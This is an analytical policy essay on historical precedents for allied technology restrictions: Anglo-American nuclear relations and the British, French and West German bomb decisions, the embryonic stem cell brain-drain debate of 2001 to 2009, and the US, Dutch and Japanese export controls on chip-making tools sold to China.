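In November 1945 President Truman and Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. By the following April the talks on putting it into practice had failed. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, explained why in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The Americans feared that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, and that the publicity would damage the talks there on international control. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted whether they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own projects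 during the war and was entitled to help with them now. Truman replied that he had meant cooperation in basic science only.

These reasons all concerned security and may have been sincere, but the refusal also protected an American commercial lead. *Stalking Horses*, a study of Britain's early nuclear engineers, describes the United States as both a vital source of knowledge for them and a competitor. The documents are not enough to separate the two motives cleanly.

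Congress then put the refusal into law. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, defined "restricted data" as data on making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material and using that material for power. American officials could not share information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Most members of Congress, including McMahon, did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted. A decision made entirely in Washington had ended an ally's access to a technology, as happened again in June 2026 with the ban on foreign access to two AI models.

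Attlee and five other ministers decided on 8 January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. The committee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of an earlier atomic plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, concluded in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that ministers felt, almost by instinct, that a great power had to have such a weapon, and that they were not responding to an immediate military threat.

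The McMahon Act probably didn't create that instinct. The Air Staff issued its formal request for a bomb about a week after Truman signed the act, too soon for the request to have been a considered reply. But the act meant that Britain could no longer get American help by holding back, so it had little left to lose in Washington by going ahead.

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. The two countries had agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally, and by Arneson's account stocks then piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. British officials complained that Washington was eager to cooperate on ore and little else, and a 1947 U.S. State Department document repeats the complaint. Hoping for goodwill, they accepted a new arrangement in January 1948, the *modus vivendi*. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before America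 used the bomb. It also gave the United States most of the available ore from then on. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, so far as American law allowed. Arneson admitted that this was less than Britain wanted.

The British were fairly open with Washington about their aims. In 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, learned that they were working on a bomb, and others mockingly called this a "discovery". In *British Plutonium Production*, Bush told the defense secretary that the British had not broken the arrangement made that January.

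### Washington offers to supply the bombs

In 1949 the Americans tried to persuade Britain to curtail its atomic weapons programme by offering to make bombs for the British in the United States. Production would stay in North America, far from Soviet bombers, as would any bomb components that war plans did not require in Britain. The British would have had weapons well before their own were ready.

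The British chiefs of staff refused because they thought a first-class power could not depend on others for such an important weapon. They proposed instead to limit the British programme in return for American bombs. Strauss and several senators opposed any such deal. The talks collapsed after February 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British project who had been spying for the Soviet Union since the war.

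The offer helps to separate two possible motives. A government that only feared being without the bomb should have accepted, since the American route was faster and cheaper. Britain wanted a bomb that Washington could not withhold, which was reasonable after 1946. The counter-offer suggests that Britain was still willing to negotiate some limit on its programme, but it would not have given up the programme altogether.

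Britain tested its first bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Conant had by then come to support sharing. In a London speech that year, reported in Harvard's student newspaper as *Research Cooperation Needed, Conant Says*, he called for a joint commission on atomic research and said "greater frankness at the outset" might have prevented much of the bad feeling.

Congress restored the exchange of weapons information in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. It amended the McMahon Act to let the US government share weapon designs with any ally that had already made "substantial progress" of its own. Only Britain qualified. The act was meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but the amendment rewarded the one ally that had built them anyway, which gave France a reason to continue its own weapons program.

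### France follows

The French government founded an atomic energy commission in 1945 without deciding whether to build a bomb. Secret preparatory work began at the end of 1954, under Pierre Mendès France, just as the allies were agreeing to rearm West Germany. Two years later American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis, and many in Paris concluded that they could not rely on Washington when their interests differed. In April 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. Charles de Gaulle came to power weeks later and kept to the timetable. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960.

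France's nuclear programme made its allies uneasy. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, told the French ambassador that he wondered "against whom it is conceived". *Introduction*, by Badalassi and Gloriant, opens their history of the two countries' nuclear relations with this remark. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told President Kennedy that the United States opposed the French programme because it made a German one more likely.

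Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, sees such opposition as part of a consistent American effort since 1945 to stop nuclear weapons spreading to allies and adversaries. The measures ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action, and were meant to protect the United States from attack and preserve its freedom of action. The McMahon Act fits this account well, but American policy in the 1950s fits it less well. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* describes President Eisenhower as relatively permissive towards European nuclear projects, including one with German participation, and Kennedy as the president who ruled out a German bomb.

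### West Germany's long hesitation

In 1954, before it had a programme, West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons on its own territory in exchange for political sovereignty. The promise did not cover production elsewhere. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the US army by a third. The report alarmed Chancellor Adenauer, who wrote that autumn that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years at most. By the end of 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. De Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, when France was close to getting its own bomb.

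Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) covers the next decade. Adenauer told Kennedy that the 1954 promise held only while circumstances stayed the same. Washington responded with a plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships and submarines that several NATO countries would own and crew together and that could fire only if all of those countries agreed. West Germany was the only enthusiastic ally. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the fleet went ahead, and the Americans quietly dropped the idea around the beginning of 1965.

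American financial pressure did not achieve much either. The United States stationed six divisions in West Germany and wanted Bonn to cover the cost in dollars by buying American arms. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, Bonn paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. The dispute was about money, not the bomb, but it makes West Germany look less obedient than its position would suggest.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required states without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. West German opponents objected to this unequal status, calling the treaty "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Officials also feared that international inspectors, some of them Soviet, would steal secrets from the country's civil nuclear industry, which was among the most advanced in the world. In response to these objections, the superpowers agreed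 that inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would carry out the checks, and that the treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely. The governing coalition was still divided, and its finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, threatened to resign over the treaty. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in October 1969 and wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, signed it on 28 November. Parliament did not ratify it until 1975.

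### Did American threats stop a German bomb?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection was not enough to stop West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw it. Gerzhoy reasons that no ally can be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years, so a frightened ally will want the bomb however strong the guarantee looks today. To stop it, the protector must both threaten to abandon the ally and promise to stay if it complies. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. Miller's (2016) sympathetic review, *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's count that twelve of America's twenty-seven Cold War clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection.

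Gerzhoy's main evidence is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, the American national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, that if West Germany refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed.

Lanoszka doubts that the threat decided anything. Barzel did not mention it in his written summary for the chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger. By then Bonn had decided against having its own bomb, and the Johnson administration had chosen patient persuasion over ruthlessness. When Brandt signed, the Nixon administration was mostly staying out of the matter, and according to one document from the time, the "absence of pressure" helped soften German resistance. If threats had been holding West Germany back, it should have become less willing to sign when they eased.

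In the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Illusions and Protectorate Reality*, based on records from more than twenty archives, the historian Andreas Lutsch disputes the premise that Adenauer's government made a committed attempt to get national control of nuclear weapons. *The German Nuclear Question, 1955-1975* gives his alternative, which he calls "limited nuclear revisionism". If he is right, American threats cannot have stopped a national bomb programme, because none existed. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* compares the main studies of nuclear proliferation and finds that they disagree on whether West Germany pursued the bomb at all. Miller also asks why Bonn would start a programme it should have expected Washington to punish. He answers that the Americans had no reputation for enforcing such limits until the 1970s.

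Gerzhoy's narrower claim, that a particular threat in 1968 led West Germany to sign, looks weak, but the broader claim that dependence limited what Bonn could do is much stronger, and Lanoszka largely concedes it. Kiesinger said in 1969 that there was nothing one could do against a superpower and that West Germany would have to sign. A year earlier, Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr had asked whether the country could risk acting "not just without, but against the allies", and thought it could not.

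### What made the difference

Nobody in London or Paris thought the bomb harmless, so disagreement about the danger does not explain why Britain and France built it. American protection does not explain it by itself either. Miller points out that Britain, France and West Germany all hosted large American forces and still took an interest in nuclear weapons.

Britain, France and West Germany differed in what they stood to lose by building a bomb. The main penalty for Britain and France was an American refusal to share nuclear knowledge, which they were not getting anyway. West Germany risked its defence, because it could not have held off a Soviet attack without its allies, and a German bomb would have alarmed them almost as much as it alarmed the Soviet Union. So many states were ready to punish West Germany that the United States hardly needed to make an explicit threat.

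West Germany also had less to give up than Britain. The 1949 offer would have required Britain to curtail a programme that was well under way and on which ministers had staked the country's rank. West Germany in 1969 gave up a weapon it was not building, kept its nuclear industry, and could still have reversed its decision if the Americans had left. By 1976 it was operating seven power reactors and could enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. The political scientist George Quester had estimated in 1970 that within several years its power stations would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

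## Embryonic stem cells and cloning: the fear of losing scientists, 2001 to 2009

A biologist can move a laboratory to another country, whereas a bomb programme depends on ore, factories and a government. When allied governments set different limits on research with human embryos, many people expected scientists to leave the stricter countries, much as governments now worry about losing AI researchers. Several studies have since measured what those countries lost.

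Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into any of the body's about 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, and researchers hoped to use them to treat Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes. Therapeutic cloning would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg, grow the resulting embryo for a few days and extract stem cells that match the patient. Reproductive cloning starts the same way but aims to produce a child, and almost every government wanted to ban it. Extracting stem cells normally destroys the embryo, so governments that saw an embryo as a human life wanted to limit that research too.

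### Three sets of rules

The American limit applied only to federal money. Since 1996 Congress had refused to fund research that destroys embryos, so Thomson had relied on Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that federal grants could pay for work on stem cells that others had extracted with private funds. President George W. Bush's administration suspended the scheme before any grants were made. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines (stocks of cells grown from one original source) that already existed.

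The president counted more than 60 such lines. Five years later, only 21 had federal approval, and all of them had been grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in patients (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for work on new lines, but laboratories had to keep that work physically separate from anything federally funded.

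Germany restricted the research itself, whoever funded it. German scientists could study existing stem cell lines but could not create new ones or clone embryos (Furman, Murray and Stern 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). A 2002 law let them import only lines that foreign laboratories had made before 1 January that year.

Britain allowed most of what Germany prohibited, under licence from a national regulator. In January 2001 the House of Lords approved rules that permitted therapeutic cloning, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001). The American announcement came seven months later, so Britain cannot have written its rules to attract scientists it had put off.

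### The failed cloning treaty

In 2001 the UN General Assembly began work on a binding treaty against cloning. Four years later, Singapore's delegate pointed out in a debate that members still agreed unanimously on banning reproductive cloning (United Nations, 2005). The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning too, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted each state to decide that for itself.

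In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put the question off for two years. The United Nations reported that Iran had proposed the delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and that Belgium supported it. A year later the committee avoided another divisive vote by giving up on a treaty and drafting a declaration.

The Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all human cloning in so far as it is "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. The G7 split, with the United States, Germany and Italy in favour and Britain, France, Canada and Japan against. Of the EU's 25 members at the time, 14 voted against, ten in favour, and Greece was absent. South Korea and Norway also voted against.

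The opponents gave several reasons:

- Britain objected that the phrase "human life" could imply a ban on all cloning. It blamed the loss of the treaty on states that would not let others permit therapeutic cloning under strict control.
- France and the Netherlands would not accept a total ban, and Belgium wanted to keep the choice at national level.
- Spain found the term "human life" confusing and preferred "human being".
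- South Korea argued that therapeutic cloning would affirm human dignity by relieving suffering.
- Japan complained that the text was hard to interpret and ignored the range of views among members.
- Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against because the declaration lacked consensus.

None of these governments mentioned investment, competition or the loss of scientists, but diplomats rarely admit to commercial motives, so their silence proves little. Their opposition to the treaty is better evidence that they had other motives. Because a worldwide ban would have come close to binding every competitor, a government that permitted therapeutic cloning only for fear of falling behind should have welcomed one. However, Britain could not have counted on its competitors being bound, since China, Singapore and South Korea also opposed a total ban and might never have ratified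 one.

### Roger Pedersen goes to Cambridge

Roger Pedersen, a stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, became the standard example of the brain drain. Manier (2007), in *A refreshing change of climate*, describes him as the first American scientist to apply for federal money for work on embryonic stem cells. On 12 April 2001 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, told him that it had suspended his application. In July he announced that he was moving to the University of Cambridge.

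Pedersen therefore decided to leave before the president announced the August policy. He told Vaughan (2012) that he still had enough money, from a University of California grant that matched a contribution from Geron, but he worried about depending on one source. As a young man he had worked at his father's sawmill, which closed after its main customer went out of business. Uncertainty about the rules had also done much of the damage before they were settled. His university had halted some of his privately funded work because it was unclear whether federal support for its overheads meant that such research had to take place off campus.

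The Medical Research Council eased Pedersen's move to Britain with a fast-track grant, under a scheme that offered up to £1 million without a detailed research proposal. But he still took a pay cut of about 50 percent, which few of his colleagues would have wanted to do. A year after his arrival, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported that there had been "no stampede" to follow him.

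By 2007 Manier had concluded that the American policy "never drove away much American research talent", but Pedersen spoke of an "invisible brain drain". Many young researchers had told him they had picked a less controversial field because embryonic stem cell research looked so uncertain. Migration figures would not include these losses.

### Job offers and plans to move

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed scientists to replace such anecdotes with data. In September and October 2005 he contacted 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and 365 gave usable replies. For comparison, in January 2006 he put similar questions to biomedical researchers who did not use stem cells, and 1,029 gave usable replies.

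His first article, *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), covered job offers from the previous year. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had an offer and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*. They were 7.5 times as likely to have had both a foreign and a domestic offer. In extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), the share with both was about 12 percent.

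These ratios are less alarming than they look. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes Levine's caution that the scientists reported too few foreign offers to support firm conclusions. A fashionable field also attracts job offers regardless of government policy. The domestic pattern was more striking. About 34 percent of the offers to stem cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11 percent of offers to the other researchers.

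For his second article, Levine asked scientists how likely they were to leave their institutions. About 34 percent of stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of other laboratory heads. Working in a state that restricted the research raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, tenure and other differences. But when asked what would matter most in a move, 37 percent of laboratory heads named the strength of their collaborators at the new institution, and only 15 percent named state funding.

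Among junior scientists, 21 percent of those in stem cell research said they would prefer to go abroad if they moved, compared with 7 percent in other fields. Levine thought this probably reflected the larger number of foreigners in stem cell research, some of whom wanted to go home. Both articles measured offers and intentions, and neither tracked who left.

### What happened to American research

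Furman and colleagues measured research output instead. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers from the United States and elsewhere cited them each year. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the US government put no special limit on RNA interference. If the American share of follow-up work dropped only in stem cells, the policy would be the likely cause.

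American output did drop, lagging 35 to 40 percent behind its expected level across the whole period. The shortfall was about 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By the last of those years, American output was statistically indistinguishable from output elsewhere. Research takes six months to a year to reach print, so the August policy can explain little of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the presidential election.

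The recovery had two main sources. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while the number by Americans alone fell much further. This suggests that scientists could avoid the limit without moving abroad, by working with people in more permissive countries. The richest universities also found private money. Output at the top 25 fell by about 33 percent on average and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions fell by 46 percent and recovered only in part. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

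Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* and found that the policy had no significant effect on the American total. The two studies conflict less than it seems. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 such papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a slump in those years hardly affects a total that runs to 2010.

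Their figures also cover other allies. The table compares each country's share of the world's papers in two fields and adds its vote on the UN declaration.

| | Rules, as Vakili and colleagues class them | Share of embryonic stem cell papers, 1999–2010 | Share of other stem cell papers, 1999–2010 | UN vote, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding limit | 34% | 29% | For |
| Britain | Flexible | 8% | 6% | Against |
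| South Korea | Flexible | 5% | 3% | Against |
| Canada | Flexible | 4% | 3% | Against |
| Australia | Flexible | 3% | 2% | For |
| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% | For |
| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% | Against |
| France | Constrained | 2% | 4% | Against |
| Italy | Constrained | 1% | 4% | For |

Germany, Japan, France and Italy each had a share of embryonic stem cell research that was half or less of their share of other stem cell research. Their constraints seem to have held back research more, and for longer, than the American limit on funding did in the United States. The policy labels are crude, since each country has one for the whole period even if its rules changed, and scientists in those countries may have shared their governments' scruples. But a scientist at Harvard could replace a federal grant with private donations, while creating a new cell line in Germany was illegal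 regardless of who funded it.

### Bidding for scientists

California used the fear of losing scientists to justify large spending. In November 2004 its voters voted 59 to 41 percent for Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over about ten years. Vaughan calls the threat of losing more researchers "a driving force" behind the proposition. The measure's text, published by the California State Controller's Office, also promised jobs, tax revenue and "world leadership" in biotechnology. A study commissioned by supporters predicted that the state would get back 120 to 236 percent of its money.

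Deborah Ortiz, a state senator, had made a similar argument for a 2002 law that explicitly legalised the research in California. She wanted to stop scientists from leaving for Korea, Singapore and Britain. By 2006 the competition was largely between American states, probably because moving from Michigan to California is much easier than moving to Cambridge, England. Connecticut had pledged $100 million, and New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland had committed smaller sums. The money came too late to start the national recovery. American output had begun to rebound in 2004, but lawsuits held up California's first grants until April 2006.

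Britain openly recruited scientists from abroad. Research Money's *Cambridge Univ opens major stem cell research centre* describes a $30 million institute under Pedersen as an attempt to take advantage of liberal laws, and the institute's officials expected to attract leading Americans. Singapore combined permissive rules with generous state support and recruited from Britain. In 2002 it attracted Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep in Scotland. Permissive rules evidently did not keep scientists from leaving Britain for a country that offered more.

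### Embryos or competition?

Disagreement about the embryo explains the allies' original positions better than competition does. The White House wanted to avoid "crossing a fundamental moral line" (American Presidency Project, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). The president kept his limit despite years of warnings about lost talent, and in July 2006 he vetoed a bill to relax it. Germany accepted a much smaller role in the field. British politicians faced less opposition at home. The Catholic bioethicist David Albert Jones told Manier that only 10 to 15 percent of people in Britain held the anti-abortion views common in America.

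Countries' votes on the UN declaration did not always match their domestic rules. France, Japan and Norway restricted the research but opposed the declaration. These votes are also hard to explain by fear of losing scientists. Norway had already given up therapeutic cloning, so a worldwide ban would have held back its competitors without requiring it to give up anything more. Pressure from a stronger ally does not explain much either, since four of America's six G7 partners voted against the declaration.

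The fear of losing scientists influenced governments more after they had taken a moral position. This fits the Californian bonds, the British fast-track grants and perhaps Germany's 2008 decision to move the cut-off date for imported cell lines forward to May 2007. Ortiz and the backers of Proposition 71 already favoured the research, and the threat of a brain drain gave them an argument that did not depend on what voters thought of embryos. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Bond to Fund Stem Cell Research*, the Californian debate was more about cost than ethics.

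President Barack Obama lifted the federal limit in March 2009. American output had already caught up by then, so the change of president probably explains the decision better than any continuing loss of research.

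## Chip-making machines: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

Since 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have all restricted sales of advanced chip-making machines to China. A Chinese company that cannot buy a Dutch lithography machine has no comparable alternative, whereas American stem cell researchers could get around a limit by finding another funder or a foreign partner.

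These controls restrict sales to China. None of the three governments has agreed to limit its own chips, data centres or AI development, and American supporters of the controls mostly defend them as a way of staying ahead. The case is therefore much better evidence of how far allies will cooperate to hold back a rival than of whether they would restrain themselves.

### What the machines do and who makes them

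A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the wafer, add layers and inspect the result. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer features. Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser and more capable chip.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The better ones, called immersion machines, put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by using a laser to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400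 million.

Immersion machines can do some of the work of EUV machines if a chipmaker exposes the same layer two, three or four times. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced 7-nanometre chips this way in 2022. The method is slow and wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and that as few as a fifth of the chips work. Because the method can still produce advanced chips, the allies have spent years arguing about older machines.

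The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV lithography machine and about 90 percent of immersion lithography machines. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with it mainly in older types. EUV took decades to develop. Nikon and Canon gave up on it, while ASML built on research from American national laboratories. Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in the other kinds of chip-making equipment. McGuire told a congressional hearing that those four and ASML hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025). He had helped design American export controls and was arguing for stricter ones.

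### CoCom, the gas pipeline and the submarine propellers

The allies had tried to coordinate export controls before, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could block another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and it left enforcement to each government.

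Its worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that built turbines under American licence. The governments of Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, whose companies had signed contracts, refused to accept American law on their own territory. France ordered its firms to deliver, and Britain forbade its firms to comply with the ban. The Europeans also pointed out that America was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Washington penalised several companies, then lifted the ban in November in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the East.

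The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair went better for the Americans. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines, and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the controls. Both companies misdescribed the goods to their governments. American officials believed that the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public in 1987 and caused an outcry in Congress, which later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan toughened its export law. Unlike the Europeans in 1982, who had never accepted the American rule, Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule that the companies broke.

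CoCom closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members cannot veto one another's sales, and they agree the control lists by consensus. Russia is a member and can block additions, so the United States had to organise the chip controls outside the arrangement.

### From one machine to an industry

The chip-tool controls began in earnest in 2019. That year the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending an EUV machine to SMIC, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

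American policy at the time aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department issued new rules on 7 October. According to McGuire, they blocked American sales of certain advanced tools to anywhere in China, and of any American tool to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. They also restricted Americans from servicing machines in those plants. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes how the same package covered AI chips and design software.

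The US rules could not work for long if ASML and Tokyo Electron took the sales that American firms lost. In January 2023 officials from the three countries met in Washington and reportedly agreed to restrict exports of lithography machines above certain performance thresholds. They have never published the terms. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced rules that did not name China. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning and etching. The Dutch rules followed in September and required a licence to export ASML's newer immersion machines.

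The United States soon sought more restrictions. In October 2023 it claimed the right to license exports of two older ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese plants, on the ground that the machines contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing of these models in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

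In December 2024 the Biden administration went further by using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. It applied the rule to any foreign chip-making tool that contained American content or a chip made with American equipment. McGuire says this covers practically every tool in the world. But the administration exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and kept urging them to tighten their own rules.

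### Where the three sets of rules differ

By November 2025 the three governments broadly agreed on which tools to keep out of all of China, but they still differed over individual Chinese plants, servicing and parts. The table follows McGuire's account, with dates for the main rules.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced tools, all of China | Blocked since October 2022 | Licence required since July 2023 (Japan) and September 2023 (Netherlands) |
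| Less advanced tools for advanced Chinese plants | Blocked since October 2022 | Only certain tools restricted |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese plants | Restricted since October 2022 | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Mostly blocked, with many firms added in December 2024 | Unrestricted, except parts specially designed for controlled tools |

The controls of all three countries also left a gap, because many immersion machines could still go to Chinese plants that claimed to make older chips. After the Dutch restricted the newer models, Chinese orders for those fell to zero and orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. These figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan investigation published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which received sales data from the five big toolmakers. By McGuire's count,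 China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

Servicing may matter as much as new sales. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without this help. A ban on servicing would therefore affect machines China already owns and cost ASML a steady source of income.

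Analysts disagree about whether the allies have the legal power to close these gaps. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments would need onerous legislation to apply controls that go beyond the Wassenaar lists. CSIS's earlier *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies generally can control some chip equipment not on those lists, and that missing powers alone do not explain the misalignment. The earlier paper's view fits events better, since both countries adopted such controls in 2023. But they have few equivalents of America's lists of banned companies, which may explain why the gaps are widest for individual plants.

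American enforcement was also uneven. Commerce put SMIC on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations in December 2020 but kept granting licences to sell to it. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. Commerce granted 110 and refused 22. Most of the licences probably covered equipment for older chips.

Despite these gaps, the controls have slowed China down. McGuire reports that China's best chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three generations behind in 2025. The American Enterprise Institute puts Chinese output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, but warns that China's immersion machines can probably print the 1.6 million AI-chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that Huawei wants for 2026.

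### Who paid

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the export controls began, even though such controls are supposed to cost exporters money. In the table below, the revenue shares for 2022 and 2023 come from ASML's annual reports, and the share for 2025 comes from *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The other figures come from the House committee.

| | China's share of ASML's revenue | China's share of immersion machines sold | China's share of all lithography machines sold |
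|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 26% | 29% |
| 2023 | 26% | 45% | 44% |
| 2024 | 36% | 70% | 59% |
| 2025 | 27% | no figure | no figure |

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives nearly a third for 2025, perhaps because that figure leaves out servicing. Tokyo Electron's share followed a similar path, rising from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44 percent a year later. *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports the 44 percent figure and gives 36 percent for America's Applied Materials.

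Much of this was stockpiling by Chinese chipmakers that expected tighter rules. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that these customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought, so some of the loss may have been postponed. Even so, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that month that the company plans around world demand for chips, regardless of which country makes them. Peter Wennink, a former chief executive, had likewise said that if China could not expand, customers would build the plants elsewhere. Both men had reason to reassure investors, but ASML's total revenue did grow from €21.2 billion in 2022 to €28.3 billion in 2024.

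American companies complain that allied firms took the customers they gave up. The House committee found some support for this. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion.

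These numbers overstate what the Americans lost to competitors. No American company makes lithography machines of the kind ASML sells, so most of ASML's gain cannot have come from sales they lost. Tokyo Electron is a better example because it competes with them directly. A fall of 56 percent to $786 million is a loss of about $1 billion a year, compared with the three American firms' total sales to China of more than $20 billion in 2024. Lam Research sold $900 million less to restricted companies in 2024 than in 2023, but $2 billion more to companies that Washington had not yet restricted.

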